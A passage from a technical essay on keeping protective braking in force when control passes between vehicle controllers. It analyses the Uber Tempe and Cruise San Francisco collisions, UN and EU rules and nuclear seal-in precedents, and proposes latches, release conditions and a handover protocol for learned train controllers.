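The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The way the car handed over control also had a weakness, because turning the wheel disengaged the whole automated system, including any slowdown it had begun. This made no difference in the crash, since she turned the wheel only 0.02 seconds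 before the impact and did not brake until after it. In a longer handover, an operator who steered first would have cancelled the computer's braking before starting to brake.

### The disabled Volvo braking

The Volvo's factory-installed AEB system could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove but switched off automatically when Uber's system was in control, an arrangement Volvo had made possible for Uber. Both companies told the NTSB that the AEB was switched off because the two systems had radars on the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret the signals, and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if it received commands from both.

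The second reason is the arbitration problem, which the companies dealt with by leaving only one system connected. This prevents conflicting commands but removes the backup. The NTSB found that Uber had increased the risk of its tests by disabling Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's detected the emergency, so most of the benefit would have come from braking immediately and hard.

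The simulation probably overstates the performance of Volvo's system somewhat. It assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also gives 43 mph (69 km/h) as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. Volvo ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB reports no test with a real car. Still, the result would have to be badly wrong for disabling the system to seem harmless.

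When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, Volvo's braking stayed on during automated driving. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to give one system priority when both command emergency braking. Solving these problems took no more than nine months. Which system has priority depends on the circumstances, but the NTSB does not describe the rule, so an outsider cannot tell whether one system could still cancel the other's braking.

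Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed deceleration to increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and made the system brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe collision, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop. These tests are weak evidence about false alarms at 70 km/h, where needless hard braking would be more dangerous.

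### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and braked to a stop, but another function then drove it on for about 6 m with her underneath.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause of the crash. It filed a partly redacted version of Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent had the car's recorded data and video but depended on Cruise's documents and engineers to interpret them. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash, relies on the same filing, so it does not independently confirm the facts.

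| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The taxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops, for less than 0.1 s |
| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off again |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels triggers an immediate stop |
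| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi could hardly have avoided the first impact. To do so, it would have had to command the brakes the moment she landed in its lane, and Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too. The second movement was avoidable and resulted from two pieces of wrong information.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity from what the car had hit and where. It took the location from its record of nearby objects just before the impact. At that moment, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact, but its milder response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane.

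The other error was in the map, which had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and did not need to move, but the label was wrong, so the software did not accept the car's position as a permissible place to stop.

Once the woman was under the car, the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, although a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the taxi stopped. No part of the system recognised that a person was there. The taxi reached 12 km/h and stopped only because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

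The software had enough information to keep the car still. It had registered a collision, and the woman's unstable classification did not affect the response because the collision rules treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user. If the rules had held the brakes after contact with a vulnerable road user anywhere on the car, it would have stayed still despite the wrong location and the wrong map. Exponent does not propose such a rule, but it follows from the findings.

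A latch that released the brakes at standstill would not have helped, because the taxi did stop for a few hundredths of a second. ETCS also requires the driver to acknowledge a trip once the train has stopped. In a car without a driver, a remote operator could do this, but only with a live view of the car's surroundings. Cruise's full recording became available at 2:14 the next morning, nearly five hours after the collision, and staff were not notified until 6:28.

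I think a car should stay where it is after contact with a person until someone has checked, because moving it can turn a survivable injury into a fatal one. Exponent likewise says that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. After a scrape with another vehicle, the car has good reason to pull over, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had designed the pullover to take the car away from moving traffic.

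### Learned predictions and written collision rules

Cruise's taxi combined learned and rule-based parts in a commercial service. A deep-learning model predicted where nearby objects would go, and a planning system used the predictions to choose the car's path. Separate collision logic compared sensor data with a threshold, assigned a severity level and determined how the car should stop. Both parts contributed to the outcome in San Francisco. The planning system considered whether the Nissan or the pedestrian might cross the taxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. The collision logic later applied its rules as written, but used an incorrect location.

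Cruise's collision rules took the location of the impact from the same object tracking that the driving software used, so a tracking error affected both. The Welsh railway had a similar weakness because the signallers' display received its data through the software thread it was supposed to check. A rule-based check can catch a learned controller's mistake only if the check's inputs are still correct, or if its rule is simple enough not to need the doubtful input.

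Cruise's safety report from 2022, which Exponent quotes, sets out what the car should do when its own equipment fails. The company distinguished five degraded states:

| State | Intended response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finish the shift, then go in for maintenance |
| 2 | Complete the journey under tighter limits and return for repair |
| 3 | Pull over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Switch to a secondary driving function, which slows the car and steers it out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
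| 5 | Stop quickly in the current lane |

State 4 resembles a Simplex design. Cruise defined a degraded state as "the presence of one or more latched failures". Equipment faults were therefore latched, whereas the stop after a collision could end by itself. The table describes what the company intended, and the San Francisco data confirm one part of this, that a wheel-speed fault did stop the car.

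General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in 2024, so this design does not show how the robotaxis now on the road work. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. If a maker claims that written rules will catch the errors of its learned driving software, an outside body should test this by introducing such errors on purpose. The Tempe and San Francisco collisions suggest good test cases, such as an object that keeps changing its classification, a mislabelled lane edge, an impact recorded on the wrong side of the car, and two systems that command the brakes at once. The simulations of the Tempe collision do not meet this standard because Volvo and Uber each tested their own product.

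### Handing control back to a person

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives and the person may stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. In the version governments adopted in 2020, the car must keep driving after this request. If the person does not respond, the car begins a controlled stop, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. Once it has stopped, it may not move off without manual input, and the automated function stays unavailable until the engine is restarted.

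This is a latch, much like the one on an ETCS trip. It might not have prevented the second movement in San Francisco, because the regulation holds the car at the end of the stopping manoeuvre, and Cruise's software had not finished its manoeuvre when the taxi first stopped. A rule of this kind would also have to cover a stop partway through a manoeuvre.

Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible even while the software is steering and braking. The driver should be ready to intervene without waiting for a formal request. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and warn them if they are not.

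A newer regulation covers cars that do all the driving themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it in June 2026. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring of their cars in use. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Much of the evidence will therefore still come from the manufacturer, although the audits add an outside check.

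The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations treaty notice (2026) dates the draft to 28 July 2026 and gives countries six months to block it. An official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, which fits the notice better than WAM's estimate of roughly one month. The United States, Canada and China are not party to the agreement that covers this regulation, but they voted for identical rules under another agreement, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals. The new rules do not cover assisted driving, so Regulation 171 still applies to it.

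The drafters were still changing the fallback requirements in the months before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum also amended about 90 regulations so that they would still apply to automated cars. The Council of the EU had listed Regulation 152 on emergency braking among the candidates for amendment, along with Regulations 157 and 171. The new rules also require cars to record safety-relevant data. For arbitration, a useful record would include each system's brake command as well as the resulting braking, because otherwise investigators cannot tell which system released the brakes.

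Research on human takeover is only partly relevant to a handover between machines. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose software that simulates the car's planned actions to find situations the car could not handle. The software first searches for another plan that avoids the handover. If there is none, the car issues a takeover request earlier than a simple warning would come and gives the driver information about the situation. The researchers planned a driving-simulator study to compare a bare warning sound with an earlier request, a later explanation, and both together, but the paper has no results.

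The earlier request and the transfer of knowledge would also help a learned controller, which could run in hot standby during the extra seconds. The proposed measurements of mental workload and trust apply only to people.

A learned controller that takes over may need an interval similar to a human driver's reaction time before its commands are reliable, and the outgoing system has to keep braking for at least that long. Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to an expected hazard, and most took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. Uber's system suppressed its brakes for one second, without an alert, partly to let the operator take over. An operator who first noticed the danger at the start of that second would usually have reacted too late. The NTSB's view that an attentive operator could have coped assumes she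 would have seen the pedestrian earlier.

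## Design measures that keep protective actions in force

A latch outside both controllers can keep a brake on when neither controller is able to hold it. Three other measures support the latch: a rule that the strongest brake demand is applied, a written release condition with a named authority to apply it, and a handover protocol. The official rules behind these measures come mostly from nuclear power and factory machinery. They concern stops and resets within one system, so they are precedents for a change of controller but not direct evidence about one.

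### A latch outside both controllers

The latch sits between the controllers and the brake and stores a single bit. When a controller starts a trip, the latch comes on and demands the brake itself. The controller can then stand down, restart or lose power without affecting the braking. Let *S* be true while any controller demands a trip, and let *R* be true while the release condition holds. The latch then follows the rule

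*L*(new) = *S* or (*L*(old) and not *R*).

The protective action stays on after *S* no longer holds, and turns off only when *R* holds and no controller is still demanding a trip. If a demand and a release arrive at the same moment, the demand takes priority.

American reactors have had to meet a similar requirement for decades under the engineering standard IEEE 603 and the older IEEE 279. In *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instructs its reviewers to look in the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, which allow a protective action to finish once it has begun. The rule also covers actions that a person starts by hand, according to *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, guidance from the NRC's predecessor, the US Atomic Energy Commission.

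Some equipment at the North Anna power station in Virginia lacked this feature. According to NRC's *Bulletin 80-06* (1980), the operating company found in 1979 that pressing a reset button after an emergency signal moved the equipment out of its emergency position. Resetting safety injection, which pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor, opened dampers that had sealed off the control room's ventilation. Resetting the system that lowers pressure in the containment building restarted fans and moved other dampers so that air bypassed the filters. Each button should have ended only the signal, but the equipment returned to its normal mode when the signal ended. A brake that stays on only while a controller commands it has the same weakness if the command ends when the controller gives up control.

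The recirculation spray pumps at North Anna also had a less obvious fault. They start on a timer, about three minutes after the emergency signal, and if an operator pressed reset before the timer ran out, they never started. A latch that responded only to running pumps would not have prevented this, so the latch has to store the start order itself. On a train, brake force takes time to build up, so a latch that responds to brake pressure could miss an order given just before a handover.

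The remedy at North Anna was to redesign the circuits so that a reset left all the equipment in its emergency mode. NRC found similar designs by the same engineering firm at two other stations, and then told every operating plant to check its own. It wanted them to examine detailed wiring schematics, because logic diagrams did not always match what the builders had installed, and to confirm the result by testing the real equipment. One utility identified 11 systems that might change position on a manual reset, according to a summary released by NRC (2020). At the Prairie Island plant, NRC's contractor found none, and the owner agreed to test this at the next refuelling of each reactor. The requirement had exceptions, and NRC (2024) lists a case in which the agency accepted a plant's reasons for leaving certain fan cooler dampers unmodified.

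The European Union's machinery regulation has a comparable rule for emergency stop buttons. The stop command must persist after the button is released, until someone deliberately disengages it. Disengaging the button may only permit a restart, not trigger one. The regulation also covers interruptions of power or communication, which resemble a handover more closely. Neither the interruption nor the restoration of either one may start the machine unexpectedly or prevent a stop that someone has already commanded. The emergency stop rule does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery, so for vehicles it is only an analogy.

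A latch prevents a trip from ending just because the controller that demanded it is gone. It cannot help if no controller demanded the trip, and it stores neither the speed restrictions nor the reason for braking. A latch can also fail, and the nuclear standard requires that no single failure within the safety system can prevent a protective action. On a train, that would mean at least two latches, either of which can hold the brake alone. Both must come on by default after a loss of power, because otherwise a restart would erase the trip, as the Welsh restart erased the speed restrictions.

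Two identical latches can still fail together because of the same software error. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes to adopt a newer edition of IEEE 603, which adds an explicit requirement to address such common-cause failures. Because a latch stores only one bit, adding a simple relay circuit alongside the software latch is a cheap way to do this.

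### The 30 m/s train with a latch

Take again the train that begins to brake at 30 m/s, 450 m before its stopping point, and loses the controller's brake command for 7 seconds. Suppose that a latch came on when the controller first commanded the brake. The train then keeps slowing at 1 m/s² during the handover. After 7 seconds its speed is 30 − 7 = 23 m/s, and it has covered

30 × 7 − ½ × 1 × 7² = 185.5 m.

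It has 264.5 m left, and from 23 m/s it needs 23² / 2 = 264.5 m to stop.

| Time since the handover began | With the latch | Without the latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s, 450 m to go | 30 m/s, 450 m to go |
| 7 s | 23 m/s, 264.5 m to go | 30 m/s, 240 m to go |
| 16.5 s | 13.5 m/s, 91 m to go | 20.5 m/s, at the stopping point |
| 30 s | Stopped at the intended point | 7 m/s, 185.5 m past the point |
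| 37 s | Stopped | Stopped, 210 m past the point |

The gap in braking disappears, and the length of the handover no longer affects where the train stops.

The latch has to come on with the first brake command, before anyone knows whether a handover will follow. If it came on only after the system detected that the controller had gone, and detection took half a second with the brakes off, the train would travel an extra 15 m and pass the stopping point at 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

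### The strongest brake demand wins

When several devices can command the brake, the safest simple rule is to apply the largest demand:

*b* = max(*b*(old), *b*(new), *b*(latch)).

The priority rule prevents one controller from cancelling another's braking, but only while both are connected. In the earlier example of the lost integral, the train's brake demand would stay at 0.6 during the overlap. Once the old controller disconnected, the demand would fall to the successor's 0.2 unless the latch held it higher.

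The machinery regulation also gives stop controls priority over start controls. The selected operating mode overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop. On a machine with several control positions, using one disables the others except for their stop controls. In a handover, this means both controllers may apply the brake, but only one at a time may request its release.

If the emergency brake needs power to release, the rule also covers controllers that have failed completely. Suppose the electric circuit that holds the brake off runs through one contact for each controller and one for the latch. Each controller and the latch must hold its own contact closed, and the brake applies if any contact opens. A broken wire or a dead controller therefore has the same effect as a brake demand.

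The circuit does not detect a controller that has frozen with its contact closed. Each controller therefore has to send a regular signal that it is still working, and a timer has to open the circuit if the signal stops. The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This time limit adds to the stopping distance. At 30 m/s, a limit of half a second adds 15 m. The signal must also come from the program that does the supervising, because the Welsh server kept its links running even though the thread between them had stopped.

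A disadvantage of taking the largest demand is that the false alarms of both controllers add up. If the old controller brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours and the new one twice, a train with both permanently connected brakes needlessly three times in that period. Brief overlaps add far fewer false alarms. With ten handovers a day and a 15-second overlap at each, connecting the new controller during the overlaps would cause one extra needless braking per train in about 33 years.

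The rule also has to define "strongest". UNISIG's interface has separate commands that allow or suppress the regenerative, magnetic shoe and eddy current brakes. If a new controller suppresses one of these, the train may lose braking force even though the main brake is still applied. Designers have to decide for each auxiliary brake whether a suppression command may take effect during a trip, and account for that decision when they calculate the stopping distance.

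A controller that has lost contact with its trackside equipment may demand braking indefinitely. Because that demand could be genuine, it is safer to transfer it to the latch before disconnecting the controller. The latch then keeps the brake on until somebody has dealt with the reason for the demand.

### Release conditions and who may apply them

A latch is only as good as the test that turns it off. The test has to be in writing, because each controller may otherwise apply its own idea of when the danger is over. It should also name the person or device that may release the brake. An operating company could use a table like this one:

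| Why the brake came on | Release condition | Authority to release |
|---|---|---|
| Small excess speed | Speed is below the limit by a set margin | The supervising equipment, automatically |
| The train passed a stop signal | Standstill and an acknowledgement | The driver, who needs the signaller's permission to continue |
| A handover failed | Standstill, and one controller holds a complete and confirmed safety state | The driver together with the control centre |
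| The vehicle touched a person | Standstill, and someone has checked around and under the vehicle | A person at the scene, or a remote operator with a live view |

Several causes can be active at the same time. Suppose a train exceeds its speed limit and then passes a stop signal. Once it has slowed, it meets the release condition for excess speed. A latch that stored only one bit and checked only that condition would then release the brake before the train had stopped. The latch should therefore record each cause separately and hold the brake until all of them are clear.

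Releasing the brake and starting to move should be two separate actions. The machinery regulation requires this for emergency stops, and a restart normally needs someone to operate a control deliberately. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. That exception should not apply to a trip after a failed handover, because designers cannot assume the controller has the information to judge the hazard.

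The regulation also limits a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery to stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do this only while able to see the machinery's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are working. Cruise's staff in San Francisco could not have met the visibility condition with the recording that arrived hours after the collision.

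A written condition prevents the new controller from releasing the brake just because its own readings look normal. But the condition causes a problem at handover if it depends on a reading that only the old controller could take. For example, if it requires a clear signal from the old national trackside equipment and the new controller has no receiver for that signal, the condition can never be met, and staff have to find a way around it. Designers should check that the equipment can still measure every part of the condition after the handover, or name a person who can judge it instead. When a train passes from one national system to another, ETCS avoids the problem by delaying the new system until the old one has dealt with its trip, and it holds the emergency brake in the meantime.

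The person with the authority can also make mistakes. A driver who acknowledges many trips may start doing so by habit, without working out what happened. A display that shows the cause would help, as would requiring a different action for serious trips than for routine ones. If nobody with the authority is available, the vehicle stays where it is, so a driverless fleet needs enough remote staff to handle several stops at once.

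### A handover protocol

The remaining safety state has to pass from the old controller (the predecessor) to the new one (the successor). The proposed sequence below combines the standby stage that UNISIG already uses with the checks that the Welsh and Hong Kong systems lacked. No railway has tested the sequence as a whole.

| Step | What happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announce | The predecessor gives the place and reason for the handover | The predecessor stays in charge |
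| 2. Hot standby | The successor processes live data but commands nothing | The predecessor stays in charge |
| 3. Send | The predecessor sends a numbered copy of the safety state | It sends the same copy again |
| 4. Read back | The successor returns what is now in its working memory | Any difference blocks the transfer |
| 5. Overlap | Both can apply the brake, but only the predecessor can request its release | A failure of either one applies the brake |
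| 6. Transfer | The switching logic moves the right to request a release to the successor in one step | The latch applies the brake |
| 7. Confirm | The successor reports that it is in charge, and a sensor confirms the brake force | The latch applies the brake |
| 8. Release the predecessor | The predecessor loses its access to the brake | It stays connected and may brake needlessly |

The message in step 3 should contain each active trip with its cause and release condition, the movement authority, the speed restrictions, and the number of restrictions. A successor that receives six restrictions and a count of seven can then tell that one is missing. Every item needs a value for "unknown" that differs from zero, as the insulin pump example shows. The read-back must come from the memory that the successor will use to supervise the train. If a communication program just returns the message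 it received, the check passes even when nothing has reached the supervising program.

UNISIG's specification supports parts of this sequence. It gives all STMs a common clock, so a successor can determine each item's age. An STM on standby can read whether the brake interface is available before it takes control, although this status does not show whether the brake is on. But only the active STM may command the brake through ETCS, so the overlap in step 5 would require a change to the interface or separate wiring.

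If the safety state or its read-back gets lost, the predecessor receives no read-back and sends the same copy again. If only the read-back was lost, the successor already has the copy, and the copy number prevents the successor from recording the same trip twice. Otherwise, a false second trip would remain after one release.

A lost confirmation in step 7 is harder to handle. The predecessor cannot distinguish a failed successor from one that has taken charge but whose confirmation was lost. More acknowledgements do not solve this, because the last one can always get lost (the two generals' problem). The protocol therefore has to be safe in both cases. The switching logic alone records which system may request a release, the predecessor keeps its access to the brake, and the latch holds the train if no confirmation arrives in time.

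A restart during the handover can invalidate an earlier check. If the successor reads back the safety state correctly and then restarts, it loses the contents of its memory, but the predecessor still has a record of the successful read-back and could proceed with the transfer. To prevent this, the successor should take a new session number at every start and include it in the read-back. The switching logic transfers control only if that number is still current. A predecessor that restarts during the overlap should come back without permission to request a release, and the switching logic should restart with the latch on.

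A new trip between the read-back and the transfer causes a similar problem because it makes the successor's copy out of date. The predecessor must send a new version, and the switching logic must accept only a read-back of the latest one. If every change in speed or position produced a new version, the transfer would never happen. The numbered copy should therefore contain only items that change occasionally, such as trips and restrictions. The successor should measure speed for itself and receive position as a separate, time-stamped value.

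If a timeout occurs before the transfer, the predecessor can carry on as long as it has valid track data. At a border between two signalling systems, that data ends at a known place, and the train has to be able to stop before it. Suppose the protocol has the same time limits as UNISIG's state changes, 10 seconds to prepare and 5 seconds to take charge. At 30 m/s the train covers 450 m in those 15 seconds and needs another 450 m to stop, so the announcement has to come at least 900 m before the border. Allowing time for a second attempt raises this to 1,350 m. If the timeout occurs after the transfer, going back to the predecessor is risky because its copy may be out of date, so the latch should stop the train.

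### What still works with a learned successor

The latch and the priority rule do not depend on how the successor works. Even if a neural network misjudges the situation completely, the brake stays on, because the network cannot release it. Engineers assessing the latch can treat the network as NRC treats equipment without a safety qualification. They assume that it fails whenever failure would do harm and works whenever working would do harm. For a train, they assume that the network does not demand braking when the train needs it and requests a release at the worst possible moment. If the train stops safely under both assumptions, they do not have to estimate how often the network makes these errors.

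This independence requires that the network cannot alter the latch. European Union law forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A learned controller should therefore not be able to adjust the release condition or its margins. Under a related UNISIG rule, no device may use a safety level above its own for messages on the train's data bus. A release request from a learned controller should likewise be trusted only to the level for which the controller is approved.

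Release conditions also work with a learned system if ordinary equipment evaluates them. If the network had to determine whether the train was at a standstill or the cause of the trip had gone, the condition would be no more reliable than the network. The network can request a release, which is useful when it has detected that the way ahead is clear, but release still requires meeting the written test and getting the named authority's approval.

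Copying the safety state is the measure that transfers least well to learned systems. The successor needs a way to represent every item in that state, and a network has an input that means "tripped" only if engineers added one and trained the network with it. Even then, the program around the network can store the trip and read it back perfectly without the trip affecting the network's commands, so the read-back shows only that the message arrived.

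A paired test is more informative. Engineers give the network two sets of inputs that are identical except for the trip. With the trip present, the network should keep braking. If its command is the same in both cases even though the train would otherwise be free to continue, the trip is not affecting the command. A recurrent network needs the same past readings in both runs, because its hidden state also affects its command. If the network keeps braking in all of 3,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A proof could give a stronger guarantee for some networks, but the result is less critical because the latch prevents the network from releasing the brake.

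Hot standby also lets engineers check the network while the old controller handles a real trip, by recording whether the network would have kept the brake on. Real trips are rare, so this produces little data, but the data comes from the actual train and includes sensor faults that the simulator's designers may have missed.

The latch also creates a situation that may not have occurred in the learned controller's training, because the network's traction commands have no effect while the latch holds the brake. A network trained to reach a target speed may respond by commanding full power, and the train would lurch forward when the latch released. The switching logic should therefore require a traction command of zero before it releases the brake, followed by a separate command to start. Training runs should include a brake that the network cannot release.

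### The costs of holding the brake

The most frequent drawback is a needless stop. Suppose a train has already slowed to its permitted speed of 20 m/s, but a latch keeps the brake on until the train stops. Stopping at 1 m/s² takes 20 seconds, and regaining speed at 0.5 m/s² takes another 40 seconds. The train covers 600 m in that minute, which would have taken 30 seconds at a steady 20 m/s, so the stop itself adds only half a minute. If the release procedure takes two minutes, it accounts for most of the delay. A faster release for well-understood causes would then save more time than a weaker latch.

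Stopping can also be dangerous. A train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it continues to the exit, and a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. The machinery regulation partly allows for this. It requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, and it permits the stop to trigger protective movements where necessary. A designer could give the latch a different action for places where stopping is dangerous, such as continuing at low speed to the end of the tunnel.

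Such exceptions depend on accurate information about where the vehicle is and what has happened. A handover may lose this information, or the information may be wrong, as it was in Cruise's taxi. A reasonable rule is to allow the exception only if a source outside the two controllers confirms the location, and never after contact with a person. On a railway, a balise at the tunnel entrance could provide the location. The rule will sometimes stop a train in a tunnel when continuing would have been safer. This is probably acceptable where false trips are far more common than fires, but a long tunnel with poor escape routes needs its own assessment.

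An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and holding its last control command would often be dangerous because the right position of a control surface changes with speed and attitude. A latch can still keep a limit or a warning in force, and it can hold engine thrust for a short time, as on the A330. It must then release only when the aircraft is in a stable flight state that the incoming pilot or controller has accepted. Suspending delivery from an insulin pump also protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but the patient cannot go without insulin indefinitely, so the suspension needs a time limit and an alarm. The machinery regulation allows for this general problem by not requiring an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

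A latch that trips too often may lead staff to bypass it. In a fleet of 100 trains that each make ten handovers a day, a false trip in one handover in 1,000 means one false trip a day. If a real danger occurs in one handover in 100,000, there is one every 100 days. Staff then see 100 false trips for every real one and may come to treat every trip as a fault. Reducing false trips to one in 10,000 handovers lowers the ratio to ten to one. The reduction should come from better sensors and fewer communication errors, because making the latch easier to release would also make it easier to release when the danger is real.

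The European Union requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including this behaviour, and it sets conditions for operating a machine with a protective device switched off. The mode selector must then disable all other modes, allow hazardous functions only while someone keeps holding a control, restrict those functions to conditions of reduced risk, and prevent any action on the machine's sensors from starting them. If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, other measures must make the working area safe. For a train with its latch bypassed, comparable conditions would be a low speed limit, a driver who must keep holding a control, and no automatic driving.

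Staff also need a legitimate way to disconnect a faulty controller. UNISIG requires that they be able to isolate an STM from ETCS without disturbing the data bus. If the only record of a trip were inside that module, isolating it could release the brake on a train that had just passed a stop signal. If the latch is outside both controllers, the trip and its release condition stay in force when staff isolate the module.

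## Learned functions in trains: architecture, proof, testing and approval

In trains, machine learning mostly takes over the driver's task of watching the line ahead. A driverless train has to detect a car on a level crossing and read lineside signals, and neural networks can recognise both in camera images. Rule-based equipment still controls the brake. A detector sends that equipment a report, for instance of an obstacle 300 m ahead, and a device other than the detector has to turn the report into braking and determine when the braking may end.

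### From a detection to a brake command

The German safe.trAIn project concentrated on the detector. Fraunhofer IKS led the work on the project's safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence, and developed PROWL, a method for recognising objects outside the conditions the detector was designed for. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the difficulty of fitting such a detector into the railway's existing approval process. The safety case is useful evidence about detection, but a complete train also needs a rule for who may release the brake.

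*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, proposes limiting learning to perception and leaving every braking decision to a conventional program, the kernel, which is an extended version of today's on-board train protection. Only the kernel can activate or release the service and emergency brakes. The perception modules detect where obstacles, signals and landmarks are and whether passengers are still boarding, and send this information to the kernel.

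Each of these modules has two channels with separate sensors. One channel uses conventional image processing or light sensors, the other uses a neural network, and a simple voting program compares their results. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter passes on the shorter distance. If they contradict each other for longer than a set period, the voter reports a failure and the kernel makes an emergency stop. A train at 120 km/h travels 33 m during each second of disagreement, so the length of that period matters. The design is limited to 120 km/h because Haxthausen and colleagues found no evidence of reliable obstacle detection at higher speeds.

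One argument is that the two channels fail independently because their methods are so different, so the probability of both failing is the product of their separate probabilities. If each channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, both would miss the same one only once in a million. But if 5% of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as fog or an obstacle the colour of the ballast, both miss about 1 obstacle in 20,000, which is 50 times as many. The argument also assumes that neither channel has systematic errors, which is the hardest part to show for a trained network.

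The kernel makes handover simpler because it keeps running when a perception module fails and a remote operator has to take over, so a brake command never has to pass from one program to another. The design also covers restarting without a driver. After a train has passed the end of its movement authority and stopped, it may move again only if the radio block centre instructs it to reverse or to continue to a safe location. Haxthausen and colleagues deliberately limit the kernel to a small set of fully specified cases like this one and leave the others to people, so trains will wait for human help more often.

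### An independent check on the network

The French software company CLEARSY tried a different division of work in a study for the International Union of Railways (Hénon, 2025, *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*). A neural network proposes the path of the track from one camera's image. A conventional safety controller then checks the proposal against an image from a second camera. It looks for a rail on each side of the path and checks that the two lines are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes. If the path passes, the controller calculates how far the track is free. Otherwise it reports a free distance of zero.

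The method works because checking a path is much easier than finding one. In this proof of concept, the network was fairly weak, with an accuracy of about 90% after training on 650 images from a train simulation game. The safety argument does not depend on that accuracy because, according to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), safety relies solely on the controller.

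The controller's rule still has to be true, and simple geometry raises a doubt about it. Hénon assumes that only free track can look like two parallel lines at the right spacing. Consider a person 0.5 m wide standing midway between the rails, 100 m from a camera on the centre line of straight track. The rails converge with distance in the image, so the person hides them only beyond the point where the gap between them looks narrower than the person. That point is at

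100 × 1.435 / 0.5 = 287 m.

The controller could therefore confirm 287 m of visible rail with a person standing at 100 m. A train at 24 m/s needs about 287 m to stop at 1 m/s², so it would start braking only 100 m from the person and hit them at about 70 km/h. A real system would also need to check the space between and above the rails, for example with lidar. Hénon expects a real system to combine several kinds of sensor, though the slides do not cover this case.

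The controller sends the free distance to the train's own control system, which applies and releases the brake. If the distance falls to zero in one image and returns to 300 m in the next, the train's system needs a rule for how long the track must look free before it releases the brake. A latch whose release condition includes a series of consistent readings would provide that rule.

### A safety analysis of driverless operation

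*Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), from the European automated-train project R2DATO, examines the modules that act on the perception system's output. It covers trains in grades 3 and 4, which have no driver. A driving module controls traction and braking, a processing module takes over the driver's reactions to incidents, and a third module stores data from the trackside. Another part of the project covers perception, and the analysis does not assume that any of the three modules uses learning.

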